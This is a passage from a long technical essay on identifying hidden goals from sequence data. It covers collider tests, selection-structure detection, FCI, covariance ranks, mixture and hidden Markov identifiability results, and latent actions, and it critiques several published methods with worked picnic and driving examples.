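The score is mean average precision, which measures how consistently a method ranks the frames that carry a label above those that don't, averaged over the labels. A perfect score is 1. Zheng and colleagues' method scored 0.25 ± 0.08, and the four alternatives scored between 0.09 and 0.12. The alternatives were two standard video models (SlowFast and a video transformer), a base model, and LEAP, which learns hidden states that change over time and has an identifiability guarantee for those states. The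 main comparison also included Algorithm 1 applied directly to the image embeddings, without estimating states.

The algorithm did better with estimated states than with the images. In theory the choice should make no difference, because the theorem assumes that each observation determines the state. The choice of representation therefore affects the result in a way the theorem doesn't describe, and some of the gain may come from that choice rather than from the logic of colliders.

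A method that ranks frames at random has an average precision for each label roughly equal to the share of frames that carry it. Wu and colleagues report 50,649 interactions in 11,398 labelled frames, or about 4.4 per frame. With 34 categories, the average share is therefore no more than about 13%. The real share is lower because several pairs often do the same thing at once, like the four pairs in "close defense" in one sample frame. If the score treats each frame separately, the alternatives may not be far above chance, while 0.25 is clearly above it but still far from giving a reliable table.

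The data consist of 11,398 individual frames from 160 videos, but Zheng and colleagues describe them as 11,398 video sequences with 55,631 interactions. Wu and colleagues' table of statistics gives 55,631 as the count for another dataset, VidVRD. The discrepancy between frames and sequences matters more, because frames from the same rally are far from independent and so provide much less evidence than 11,398 separate sequences would.

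### A robot arm with spliced tasks

Zheng and colleagues also describe an experiment on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, but report no result for it. They trained separate controllers to open a door, close it and open a drawer, stopping training when each succeeded 60% of the time. They collected about 300 successful runs and 300 of mixed quality from each controller. They cut the runs into chunks of 30 to 60 steps and, with probability 0.8, spliced chunks from the opening and closing tasks into one run. This produced about 2,400 runs that switch task 2.1 times on average. A learning system would use the inferred tasks to choose what to practise, and would be tested after only 10,000 samples on closing the drawer, a task absent from the training data.

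The task labels come from changes in the door's angle. These changes are a physical effect of the arm's actions, so the labels are much closer to the theorem's idea of a task than an embedding is. But random splicing makes the timing of tasks differ from run to run. At step 100, the arm may be opening the door in one run and closing it in another, so the 2,400 runs can't serve as 2,400 samples for a single table.

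## Goals that are never measured: reading them from selection

The segment theorem requires a value of every task for every sequence, but the tests in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) use only the steps. They are meant for data in which someone kept a sequence only if it met a goal, but did not record the goal. This selection can create a different pattern of dependence among the steps than ordinary influence does.

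Suppose the person in the picnic example logs each afternoon, then deletes the log unless total spending matched a budget. The observer sees the surviving afternoons and knows nothing about the budget or the deletions. Each log has four steps:

- X₁ is how much the person spends at the supermarket.
- X₂ is how much food is in the bag.
- X₃ is how hungry the person is at the park.
- X₄ is how much the person spends at the kiosk.

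Each step influences the next. The budget is a selection variable S, with arrows X₁ → S ← X₄. The budget is an effect of the spending by construction, whether or not goals in general are effects of behaviour.

Someone else might watch the budget during the afternoon and buy less at the kiosk after an expensive trip to the supermarket. This person deletes nothing, and the arrow is X₁ → X₄. The method should report an influence and no selection, even though this is the person who actually tried to keep to the budget. It tests for goals that determined which sequences were kept, which need not be the ones that guided the behaviour.

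### Telling a filter from an influence

Zheng, Tang and colleagues distinguish three links between an earlier step X_i and a later step X_j:

- selection pair: X_i → S ← X_j, where S is hidden and every surviving sequence meets it
- direct relation: X_i → X_j
- confounded pair: X_i ← C → X_j, where C is a hidden common cause

In the example, the useful comparison is between supermarket spending and hunger, given the food in the bag and the kiosk spending.

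If supermarket spending directly influences kiosk spending, X₁ and X₃ are dependent given X₂ and X₄. X₄ is a collider on the path X₁ → X₄ ← X₃, so conditioning on it opens the path.

If the filter is the only link between X₁ and X₄, then X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂ and X₄. The path is now X₁ → S ← X₄ ← X₃, and conditioning on X₄ blocks it because X₄ is not a collider on that path. Once we know the kiosk spending, knowing how hungry the person was doesn't help us predict what they spent at the supermarket.

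Leaving X₄ out reverses both results:

| Link between X₁ and X₄ | X₁ and X₃ given X₂ and X₄ | X₁ and X₃ given X₂ only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct relation | dependent | independent |
| Selection pair | independent | dependent |
| Both | dependent | dependent |
| Confounded pair | dependent | independent |

Suppose X₁ has variance 1 and each later step equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1. If X₁ is also added to X₄, the partial correlation of X₁ and X₃ is −0.41 given X₂ and X₄, and 0 given X₂ alone. Suppose instead that X₁ has no direct influence on X₄, but we keep only sequences in which X₁ + X₄, plus noise of variance 1, has one particular value. The partial correlation is then 0 given X₂ and X₄, and −0.26 given X₂ alone.

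### The theorems and their conditions

Zheng, Tang and colleagues prove two theorems, both of which assume the Markov condition, faithfulness, and that causes come before their effects. Theorem 3.2 also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It says that the distribution of the surviving sequences then determines every selection pair and every direct relation, if the graph meets certain structural conditions. For a selection pair X_i and X_j, these are:

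- X_j has a link to the step just before it, and that step isn't X_i.
- X_i has no link to the step just after X_j.
- X_j is not the effect of several direct relations that skip over steps.
- If only one step lies between X_i and X_j, then X_i does not influence it.

For any other linked pair, X_j must again have a link to the step before it. If X_j also contributes to a selection, X_i must have no link to the step before X_j. If only one step lies between X_i and X_j, X_i must have no link to the step after X_j.

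The last condition excludes, for example, an afternoon in which a long trip to the supermarket itself makes the person hungry, which adds the arrow X₁ → X₃. X₁ and X₃ are then dependent whatever we condition on, so the comparison above can't distinguish the version with a budget filter from the version with a direct influence. Both imply only one independence, between X₂ and X₄ given X₁ and X₃.

The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the step before X_j isn't X_i, which rules out goals that link neighbouring steps. Suppose that supermarket spending, not hunger, directly influences kiosk spending, and that the person deletes every afternoon on which kiosk spending was out of proportion to hunger. The filter now acts on X₃ and X₄ instead of X₁ and X₄. If the steps take finitely many values and every combination is possible, this process can produce exactly the same distributions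 as the budget filter, namely those that are a product of four factors, one for each side of the square X₁–X₂–X₃–X₄–X₁. The data show that kiosk spending contributes to some filter, but concluding that supermarket spending is the other contributor requires the ban on neighbouring steps.

Many everyday goals violate this ban. If a picnic requires shopping, packing and driving in immediate succession, it is outside the theorem.

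Under Theorem 3.4, which allows hidden common causes, the distribution also determines which pairs of steps are confounded. The theorem needs further conditions, and the most restrictive is that no step belongs to more than one confounded pair. This excludes weather that influences three of the steps, or an intention that guides the whole afternoon. The steps in a confounded pair also can't take part in direct relations that skip over steps, and they can't form a selection pair with each other.

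Even with these conditions, the theorem fails for the first step of a sequence. For example, the conditions allow a chain of five steps with a hidden common cause of X₁ and X₅. Replacing the hidden cause with a direct arrow from X₁ to X₅ gives the same set of possible distributions, because if X₁ copies the hidden cause exactly, the hidden cause can produce any dependence of X₅ on X₁ that the arrow can. To tell the two apart, we need an earlier step that influences X₁.

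### The algorithm

The algorithm has three stages. In the first, it tests whether each pair of steps is dependent given all the other steps before the later of the two. With the budget filter, X₁ and X₃ test as dependent given X₂, because a path through S and X₄ connects them. The algorithm therefore repeats the test with certain later steps added, here X₄, and drops the pair if the dependence disappears.

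In the second stage, the method labels each remaining pair X_i and X_j as a selection pair, a direct relation or both. To do this, it finds a step X_k between them that has no link to X_i, usually the one just before X_j, and compares X_i with X_k as in the table above.

The third stage looks for hidden common causes, which the second stage misclassifies as direct relations. If a hidden cause C influences both X_i and X_j, the earlier tests also produce a false direct relation from X_{i−1} to X_j, because they condition on X_i, a collider on the path X_{i−1} → X_i ← C → X_j. The algorithm retests X_{i−1} and X_j without conditioning on X_i. If they are now independent, it replaces both direct relations with a confounded pair.

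As printed, the second and third stages contain a mistake. The tests that leave out a collider still condition on a step that the collider influences, which reopens the path. In the second stage, that step is X_{j+1}. Suppose the numerical example with a direct relation has a fifth step, equal to X₄ plus noise of variance 1. The partial correlation of X₁ and X₃ given X₂ and X₅ is −0.26, so the algorithm reports a selection that doesn't exist. Zheng, Tang and colleagues' eight-step illustration has the same mistake. They take X₁ and X₄ to be independent given X₂, X₃, X₆ and X₈, although both influence X₅, which influences X₆.

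Leaving out X_{j+1} fixes the test unless X_j affects, through later steps, a step that a filter uses. In that case the filter is an effect of the collider, and the observer cannot avoid conditioning on it.

The third stage is harder to repair. If every step from X_i to X_j influences the next, X_{i−1} and X_j are dependent whichever steps we condition on, because any step that blocks the chain between them is also an effect of the collider X_i. The distribution can still contain evidence of the hidden cause in a Verma constraint, an equation that is not a conditional independence and that the algorithm doesn't test for. Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* that graphs with the same independences can differ in these constraints.

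### Simulations

Zheng, Tang and colleagues simulated sequences of 8 to 20 steps from linear Gaussian models. They started with a chain, removed half of its links, and added random numbers of selection pairs, confounded pairs, and direct relations that skip over steps. They sampled until they had 10,000 sequences in which every selection variable was above its mean, and ran each setting ten times. They used Fisher's test, as Zheng and colleagues later did for the segment theorem.

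When the graphs met the structural conditions, the algorithm recovered selection pairs as well as the other links. It did worse on graphs that violated the conditions, where it found nearly all the direct relations between neighbouring steps but also reported false ones, some of which were confounded pairs. With only 1,000 sequences, it found most of the selection pairs, though the results varied more from run to run. Removing half of the chain's links makes the mistakes in the printed tests less harmful, because the collider then often has no effect on the next step. That may be why the algorithm did well.

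The number of tests grows with the square of the number of steps, and the algorithm handled about 600 steps in an hour on ordinary processors. For these larger graphs, the experiment used at most ten selection pairs so that enough sequences would remain after selection. If ten independent filters each keep half of the sequences, only about one in a thousand passes all ten.

### Two pieces of music

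Zheng, Tang and colleagues also applied the algorithm to guitar parts from the Eagles' *Hotel California* and the string part of César Franck's *Panis Angelicus*. They reason that a composer selects combinations of notes to suit an artistic aim, so the finished piece should show signs of selection. Each step was one bar of the guitar music or two bars of the hymn, about three seconds in both cases.

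In both guitar parts, the algorithm reported a selection pair between bars 1 and 5. It also linked bars 1 and 8 in one part, and bars 5 and 8 in the other. Zheng, Tang and colleagues connect these results to the Andalusian cadence, a chord progression common in flamenco. In the hymn, they relate the selection pair between segments 4 and 6 to two lines of the Latin text, "figuris terminum" and "Manducat Dominum", though the algorithm did not use the words.

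The theorems require many sequences, each with one value for every step, but a recording is a single sequence. To get more sequences, Zheng, Tang and colleagues converted the sound of each bar into a frequency spectrum between 20 Hz and 20 kHz, rescaled it to match human hearing, and sampled values from it. In effect, they treated each frequency as a separate sequence.

The individual frequencies are not valid repeated samples. A single plucked string produces energy at many related frequencies, so the samples are far from independent. They also don't come from one distribution, because an instrument is louder at some frequencies than at others in every bar. This shared loudness pattern acts as a hidden common cause of all the bars, which Theorem 3.4 excludes. The composer also accepted or rejected whole passages, not individual frequencies, so the selection the theorems describe never acted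 on these samples.

The reported links may therefore reflect only similarities in sound between bars, for example where a chord returns. A better test would use several hundred pieces in the same form, with one measurement per bar. Even then, signs of selection would appear only if composers had discarded pieces that failed to meet their aims. A composer who worked towards an aim from the start would produce direct relations, as the person who watched the budget did.

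### How many goals there are, and what they are

When the method works, it identifies which steps a filter used, but not the content of the goal. For example, the same selection pair, X₁ and X₄, could result from a rule that total spending must equal £20 or a rule that both purchases must come from the same wallet.

The number of goals is also uncertain. Zheng, Tang and colleagues note that if every pair in a set of steps is a selection pair, the independences are the same as if all the steps fed into a single selection variable. They suggest merging the goals for simplicity, since requiring several goals together is the same as requiring one compound goal.

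The full distribution sometimes contains more information. Carey and colleagues consider three yes-or-no steps of which exactly one is "yes", each with probability one third. A single filter on all three steps can produce this distribution by rejecting every other sequence, but three filters that each act on one pair of steps cannot. To rule out "no" for all three steps, one of these filters would have to reject "no, no" for its pair, which would also rule out the sequence in which only the remaining step is "yes".

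Carey and colleagues prove that if one filter uses only steps that another filter also uses, an observer can't detect whether the smaller one has been removed, even by forcing steps to take chosen values. This is a problem for one of the hopes behind the music experiment. Zheng, Tang and colleagues suggest that selection might reveal a hierarchy of a composer's aims, with one for the whole piece and smaller ones for individual passages. But if the overall aim depends on every bar, it covers all the bars the smaller aims use, so the smaller aims can't be detected.

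A single goal can also go undetected. In a chain without hidden common causes, any pattern created by selection on the first two steps could also come from the influence between them.

### What a general-purpose algorithm can conclude

The standard method for data with both hidden common causes and selection is the FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm. It doesn't assume a known time order or the structural conditions above. *Online Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) sets out its steps. FCI first links every pair of variables, with a circle at each end to show that the link's direction is unknown. It then removes links between variables that are independent given some set of others, and replaces circles with arrowheads or tails where the independences determine which is correct. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable causes neither the one at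 the other end nor any selection variable. A tail means that it causes at least one of them, perhaps indirectly.

For the budget filter, FCI returns a square of four links, each with a tail at both ends. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives this pattern as a case where selection must be present and involve all four variables. That is correct, because food and hunger affect the budget indirectly, through kiosk spending. But FCI doesn't show which links come from the filter and which come from one step influencing another.

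Dai and colleagues note that FCI extracts everything that can be learned from conditional independences alone. The method of Zheng, Tang and colleagues gives a more specific result because it assumes more about the graph, including that goals never link neighbouring steps. An observer who doubts that assumption can rely only on FCI's result and whatever the time order adds to it.

Conditional independence sometimes reveals very little about selection. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson 2013, a reissue of a 1995 conference paper) shows how to interpret FCI's output when selection is possible. If the data contain only two variables and they are dependent, an influence of one on the other, a hidden common cause and selection can each explain the dependence.

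Experiments can distinguish selection from a direct influence or a hidden common cause. If an experimenter fixes the kiosk spending each afternoon, and the person still deletes the logs of afternoons that miss the budget, the distribution of supermarket spending in the surviving logs will change, even though the supermarket visit came first. Neither a direct influence of supermarket spending on kiosk spending nor a hidden common cause could have this effect. *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Selection Bias and Latent Confounders* (2025) uses a similar pattern to detect selection between genes, where an intervention on either gene changes the recorded distribution of the other.

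### Using covariances as well as independences

Observers who can't run experiments can learn more by assuming that influences are linear. Dai and colleagues assume that the variables follow a linear Gaussian model before filtering, and that the filters depend on weighted sums of the variables. They study the ranks of blocks of the covariance matrix. The rank of a block is the number of separate sources needed to account for the covariances between two groups of variables.

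Suppose a hidden variable L influences four steps with strengths λ₁ to λ₄, and nothing else connects them. The covariance of steps i and j is λ_iλ_j times the variance of L, so

c₁₃ c₂₄ = c₁₄ c₂₃.

This means the block of covariances between steps 1 and 2 and steps 3 and 4 has rank 1. No two of the steps are independent, whatever we condition on, so FCI can't distinguish this graph from one in which the four steps influence one another directly, but we can distinguish them by the ranks.

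They can't always distinguish a hidden cause from a filter, though. Take four independent steps and keep a sequence only if a weighted sum of them falls in a certain range. If b_i is the slope from regressing step i on that sum before filtering, and v and v′ are the variances of the sum before and after filtering, the covariance of two different steps becomes

c_ij = b_i b_j (v′ − v).

The equation c₁₃ c₂₄ = c₁₄ c₂₃ therefore holds again, and all the corresponding ranks are the same as for the hidden cause.

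The signs of the covariances can help distinguish a filter from a hidden cause. With a hidden cause, the product c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃ is positive. A filter that keeps sums within a range, as a budget does, makes v′ smaller than v, so the product is negative. But a filter that keeps only extreme sums can make v′ larger than v, and the signs then match those of a hidden cause.

In more complicated graphs, Dai and colleagues find ranks that only graphs with selection could produce, even though the observed variables have no conditional independences. They haven't yet fully worked out which graphs share the same ranks. Their result also helps explain how Fisher's test could work in the simulations of Zheng, Tang and colleagues. Filtered data are no longer Gaussian, but a partial correlation that the graph forces to be zero stays zero if the filter is linear.

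The method can also recover relations among variables that nobody measured. Each hidden variable needs at least two indicators, such as survey questions about the same trait, that depend on no other variable in the graph. The observer also has to know in advance which indicators belong to which hidden variable, as Dai and colleagues did in their simulations. If the filter acts on the hidden variables, the observer can infer the conditional independences among them from the ranks among the indicators, then use FCI on those independences. Dai and colleagues tried this on the World Values Survey, with 259 questions covering 13 variables. In Canada, China and Germany, the results suggested selection on social trust, perhaps because trusting people are more willing to fill in a questionnaire.

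## Goals as hidden causes: recovery up to relabelling

In a goal-conditioned policy, the goal is a cause of the actions, so people with the same goal tend to act alike. If nobody recorded the goals, the log is a mixture of sequences from several groups of people, with nothing to show which group each sequence came from. An observer can sometimes work out from such a log how common each goal is and how people with that goal behave, even if the log includes failed attempts. The recovered groups have no names, so the answer is unique only up to relabelling.

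In the simplest case, the goal stays the same for the whole trip and nothing else connects one action with another, so the actions are independent given the goal.

### Why two junctions are not enough

Suppose half of all drivers want to reach the park and half the post office. At each junction, drivers heading for the park turn left with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. The observer sees only the turns.

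Half of the drivers turn left with probability 0.9 at each junction, and the other half with probability 0.1. At a single junction, half of all drivers turn left, which would also happen if everyone tossed a coin. With two junctions, the chance of two lefts is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. The chance of two rights is also 0.41, and each mixed route has a chance of 0.09. Coin tossers would take each route a quarter of the time, so the observer can tell that there is more than one group. But a 40/60 mix of drivers who turn left with probabilities 0.990 and 0.173 fits all four figures equally well. Under the 50/50 mix, someone who turned left and then right is equally likely to be in either group, but under the 40/60 mix they have only a 4% chance of being in the left-turning group.

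A third junction separates them, because the chance of three lefts is 0.365 for the true mix and 0.391 for the other.

If the probabilities can vary from junction to junction, two goals and two junctions involve five unknowns: the share of drivers with the first goal, and the chance of a left turn for each goal at each junction. The four routes supply only three free probabilities. With three junctions there are seven unknowns and seven free probabilities. Equal counts don't guarantee a unique answer, as Goodman's model showed, but here we can solve the equations. Let π be the share of drivers with the first goal, and δ_j the difference between the two goals in the chance of a left turn at junction j. The covariance of the turns at junctions j and k is

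c_jk = π(1 − π) δ_j δ_k.

Let m be the average product of all three turns' deviations from their means. It equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) δ₁δ₂δ₃, so

m² / (c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

The left side can be computed from the log, and the right side determines π up to swapping the two goals. The differences δ_j then follow from the covariances. With two junctions, the observer has only c₁₂, which depends on both how common the goals are and how differently people behave, so the observer can't separate the two. The method needs all three covariances to be nonzero, so the goal has to affect behaviour at all three junctions.

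The solution describes the groups, but it identifies an individual's goal only with some probability. In the example, a driver who turned left three times has a 99.9% probability of heading for the park, and one who turned left twice and right once has a 90% probability.

### Kruskal's condition

Allman and colleagues extend this to any number of goals, using a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For each measurement, write a table with one row per goal, listing the probability of each outcome. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose there are r goals, each with a positive probability, and three measurements that are independent given the goal. Their joint distribution determines the share of each goal and all three tables, up to relabelling, if

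I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

A choice between left and right has only two outcomes, so the rank at each junction is at most 2. With two goals, the three ranks must add up to 6, so the goals have to differ at every junction, as above. With three goals, the ranks must add up to 8, so three junctions are too few.

The observer can avoid this problem by treating several junctions as one measurement. Two junctions have four joint outcomes, enough to distinguish up to four goals. Allman and colleagues group yes-or-no measurements in this way to show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 of them are enough for r goals, where the brackets mean rounding up. Five measurements are therefore enough for three goals, one more than in Goodman's model, and fifteen are enough for a hundred goals.

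That result is generic, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible settings of the probabilities. The obvious exception is two goals that lead to identical behaviour, because any split of drivers between them fits equally well. Another is three goals where drivers with the third always behave like the average of drivers with the other two. Any two rows are then linearly independent but all three are not, so the ranks add up to only 6. As with faithfulness, whether such coincidences are rare in practice depends on how the behaviour came about. For example, drivers who haven't decided between the park and the post office might well act like the average of those who have.

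There is also a nonparametric version, in which each measurement can be anything from a speed to a video frame. Three measurements are enough to recover any number of goals, as long as no goal's distribution on any of them is a weighted sum of the other goals' distributions. Allman and colleagues point out that an observer could in principle check this condition from the data, because it holds if each measurement's joint distribution with some other measurement has rank r. Their results assume that r is known.

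### Goals that change during the trip

A driver heading for the park may decide halfway to go to the post office instead. A hidden Markov model allows the goal to change. In this model, the goal at each step depends only on the previous goal, and what the observer sees at each step depends only on the current goal.

Three consecutive steps can still be enough, because the three observations are independent given the middle goal, just as they were given the fixed goal. Suppose the drivers in the example keep their goal from one junction to the next with probability 0.75. Those who want the park at the second junction turned left at the first with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the others with probability 0.3. The same probabilities hold for the third junction. The neighbouring turns therefore carry information about the middle goal, though less than the middle turn does.

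*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines the model up to relabelling under three conditions: the number of goals is known, the distributions of observations under the different goals are linearly independent, and the matrix of transition probabilities between goals has full rank. The last condition fails if drivers choose a new goal at random at every junction, and the turns are then independent, like coin tosses. Drivers who nearly always switched goals would satisfy the condition, because the current goal would still predict the next.

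The transition condition is necessary even when the behaviours are distinct. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) constructs a counterexample by splitting one hidden state into two. For instance, drivers who want food might choose between the supermarket and the kiosk independently at each step, with fixed probabilities. The record then contains only the average of the two behaviours, and many different pairs of behaviours have that average.

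Longer blocks are needed when each observation has few possible values. Allman and colleagues prove that 2r − 1 consecutive left-or-right turns are generically enough for r goals, so five goals need nine junctions. If each observation can take ten values, three consecutive observations are enough for five goals. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) uses the same argument, applying Kruskal's condition to records in which each observation is a whole curve.

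### Choices that change the state

In a hidden Markov model, an observation can't influence the next one, but a lane change determines which lane the driver is in at the next step. Two turns may therefore be related through the driver's position on the road as well as through the goal. Economists have the same problem with people and firms whose past choices limit their present ones. They call the hidden groups "types" and assume that each type follows its own Markov process, in which the next observation depends on the current one and the type.

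Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, showed how to recover three independent measurements from a sequence. Three periods of data are enough in some simple cases, but the method needs six if past choices affect present ones. With six, the observer picks a value x and keeps only the sequences with that value at steps 1, 3 and 5. Steps 2, 4 and 6 are then independent given the type, because a known value blocks every path between them.

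This argument has a gap, which Higgins and Jochmans (2023) explain in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*. The observer has to repeat the analysis for each value of x, and each analysis returns the types in an arbitrary order. The analysis for the left lane might find one group that changes lanes often and one that rarely does, but the observer can't tell which of these corresponds to which group in the right lane. With ten values of x and three types, there are 6⁹, or about ten million, ways to match the types across values. Without the right match, the observer doesn't know how any type behaves overall. Higgins and Jochmans list several papers that had relied on the earlier result.

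They also give a proof that needs only four steps, if the type is fixed and three conditions hold:

- For each value x, the table of what comes before x against what comes after it has a rank equal to the number of types. The observer can test this.
- For each x, the types differ in how likely they are to return to x by some route.
- There is one value that is connected to every other by a route that all types sometimes take.

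The third condition solves the matching problem. A person's type doesn't change along a route, so the route links the labels at one end to those at the other. We can therefore recover each type's share, starting distribution and all its transition probabilities, up to a single relabelling.

The lane-changing driver in the earlier example meets these conditions if the goal stays fixed. If each observation combines the lane and the move, four steps determine both policies and how common each goal is. The policies differ only in the left lane, but that is enough to distinguish them because drivers in the right lane sometimes end up there.

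Higgins and Jochmans tested estimation on simulated data with 500 sequences of four steps. 40% of the sequences came from a type that tended to switch between two options, and the rest from a type that tended to stay with the same one. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated share of switchers averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the estimated transition probabilities had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06. The sample was small by the standards of the segment tests, but the types were very different and their number was known.

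### A condition that ordinary goals fail

*Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* (Hu and Shum, 2012) lets the hidden variable change over time and respond to earlier actions. Identification requires five periods of data, or four if the process follows the same rules in every period. In a draft of the paper, Hu and Shum (2008) discuss Harold Zurcher, a depot manager who decided when to replace bus engines. The observer knows the mileage and the decisions, but not Zurcher's health or the condition of the roads.

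Their proof combines observed distributions into a matrix, or its continuous counterpart. Each eigenvector is the distribution of the next observation for one value of the hidden variable. For this to work, different hidden values must produce different distributions, and the eigenvalues must be distinct. Each eigenvalue is a ratio. For a hidden goal g, with x and y two possible observations at one step and x′ and y′ two at the next, it is

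k(g) = p(x′ | x, g) p(y′ | y, g) / [p(y′ | x, g) p(x′ | y, g)].

The ratio k has to vary with g, but for an ordinary goal it doesn't. Suppose each observation is a state and an action, and the goal affects only which action the agent takes in a given state. Each probability in k is then the chance of reaching the new state, which doesn't depend on the goal, multiplied by the chance of taking the new action in that state, which does. The action probabilities for x′ and y′ each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel, and k is the same for every goal, however much the agent's behaviour differs between goals.

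Road conditions that affect the mileage can meet the requirement, but Zurcher's health can't if it affects only the decision to replace an engine. The ratio can vary with a goal if the agent's choice also depends directly on its previous action, or if the record leaves out the actions.

To put the labels in order, Hu and Shum also need to know in advance some feature of behaviour, such as an average, that always rises with the hidden variable. This works for a patent's hidden profitability, another of their examples, because more profitable patents are more likely to be renewed. It works less well for destinations, because drivers heading for the park turn left from one side of it and right from the other. The observer would have to know the layout and what each goal implies at every point.

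Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, apply the same approach to robots. Their hidden variable, which they call a context, could be wind that changes how a robot's movements turn out, or the object the robot is supposed to reach. The context can change over time. They prove that four consecutive observations, from two steps before the current one to one step after it, determine the probability distribution of the current context up to an invertible transformation, which is a relabelling if the context is discrete. They assume the Markov property, enough variety in the observed transitions, and distinct values of k for distinct contexts.

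Feng and colleagues consider the last assumption mild, because different dynamics or rewards often lead to visible shifts in behaviour. But by the calculation above, a target object that affects only the robot's choice of action leaves k unchanged. They checked their assumptions in simulations with changing wind, which acts on the robot's motion directly, so the check doesn't apply to goals.

Ada-Diffuser is a planning system that infers the context and then generates movements to suit it. Feng and colleagues report improved performance across 8 environments and 23 settings. This shows that the inferred contexts are useful, but they could be useful without matching the true ones.

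None of these theorems covers a driver whose goal changes along the way and affects only the choice of lane. Higgins and Jochmans require a fixed goal, while the other two results require the goal to influence the road. The goal may still be recoverable, because these conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

### Learning from differences between people

Sometimes the hidden variable is the action itself. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing, and asks whether an observer can tell if a viewer is using a remote control or the television is faulty.

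With one viewer, this is impossible. Suppose channels 1 and 2 are equally likely to appear next. There could be two equally common hidden actions, one that always produces channel 1 and one that always produces channel 2. Or one action could produce channel 1 three quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time. Both explanations predict the same video. A longer recording helps with a persistent goal but not here, because each action affects only the next picture, so the observer gets only one measurement of it.

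Schur's solution is to record several demonstrators and note who is who. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, their actions must be responsible, provided that the set works in the same way for everyone. The distribution of the next observation for demonstrator e in state o is

p(o′ | o, e) = Σ_a p(o′ | o, a) π_e(a | o),

where the first factor on the right is the effect of action a and the second is how often e takes it. Many combinations of effects and policies fit this equation. Schur selects the one in which the effects of the actions are least spread out, and proves that it is correct up to relabelling if the number of actions is known, their effects are linearly independent, and the demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered".

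The last condition is much stricter than the diversity of policies Schur describes. With two actions, it requires that in every state one demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Suppose a button always changes the channel, and one viewer presses it 90% of the time and another 10%. The least spread-out explanation is that the first viewer always takes an action that works 90% of the time, while the second always takes one that works 10% of the time. This is wrong about both the button and the viewers. With more actions, nobody has to stick to a single one, but for each action there must be demonstrators who never take it in that state. The condition fails if people occasionally do something at random.

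The labels are again recovered separately for each state. Schur matches them across states by assuming that the effects of actions vary continuously, that no two actions have the same effect, and that the states form one connected space. A few labelled examples are then enough to name the actions. The paper proposes a way to train neural networks on this principle but reports no experiments.

The same reasoning applies to goals if the log records who is driving and different drivers favour different destinations. With three junctions, though, the observer doesn't need extremes. In the first example, the observer could recover two goals even though nobody's behaviour was certain.

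### How long, how distinct and how many

Longer tasks are harder to detect with the segment theorem, but when the goal is a cause, a longer trip makes the goal easier to recover because the observer gets more measurements of it. If park drivers turn left 60% of the time and the others 40%, three junctions give little evidence of any one driver's goal. After a hundred junctions, the drivers' shares of left turns cluster around 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in each group.

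Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation*, divide videos into actions by assuming that what a person is doing changes more slowly than what the camera records. They prove that five adjacent frames determine the slow and fast hidden variables together, up to an invertible transformation. A penalty on rapid change helps their system separate the slow variables from the fast ones. The system outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks, but its training included an ordered list of the actions in each video, so this wasn't a test of recovery from behaviour alone.

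When trips are short, goals that produce similar behaviour take far more data to recover. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, telling the original equal mix from its 40/60 rival takes about 90 three-junction trips at the 5% threshold, using the quantity m. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, telling an equal mix from the corresponding 40/60 one takes about 360,000 trips, even though both mixtures are equally identifiable in theory.

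The observer also needs a limit on the number of goals. Without one, eight goals, each dictating one of the eight possible routes, can perfectly explain any record of three left-or-right turns. Under Higgins and Jochmans' first condition, the number of types equals the rank of an observed table, but the length of the sequences limits how many types the method can handle. With two possible observations at each step, four steps allow two types and six steps allow four. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) describes choosing this number as a critical part of using such models.

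Even the correct number of groups may not equal the number of goals, because any lasting difference can separate the groups. Two goals and two kinds of weather can produce four groups, with no way to tell which pairs share a goal. Five separate tasks that each person may or may not have can produce 32 groups. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) fits three types to farmers' yearly choices between corn and soybeans. All three almost always plant corn after soybeans, but they differ in how often they plant corn twice in a row. The model gives each type its own payoffs, but lasting differences in soil could divide the fields in the same way even if every owner had the same aim.

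## What a task is about: relevant features and rewards

Even a correct task table doesn't show what each task is about. An observer can learn more by finding which features of the situation a task depends on. Recovering the agent's reward function would also show whether the agent wants more or less of those features.

### Finding the features that matter

Suppose the state of a picnic at some moment has three variables: the amount of food x, the gap y between the temperature and a comfortable one, and the shade z of the car's paint. The picnic gets a score g = u(x, y, z), and a variable is relevant if changing it can change the score. The observer has a photograph of each picnic. The photograph fully determines the state, but the observer doesn't know how to read the three variables from it.

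A model trained on the photographs will describe the state with its own variables, which may mix the real ones. Suppose the score depends only on the food, x, and not on the car's paint, z. A model with the variables x + z and z can still predict the score perfectly by subtracting the second from the first. But it needs both variables to do so, which makes the paint look relevant.

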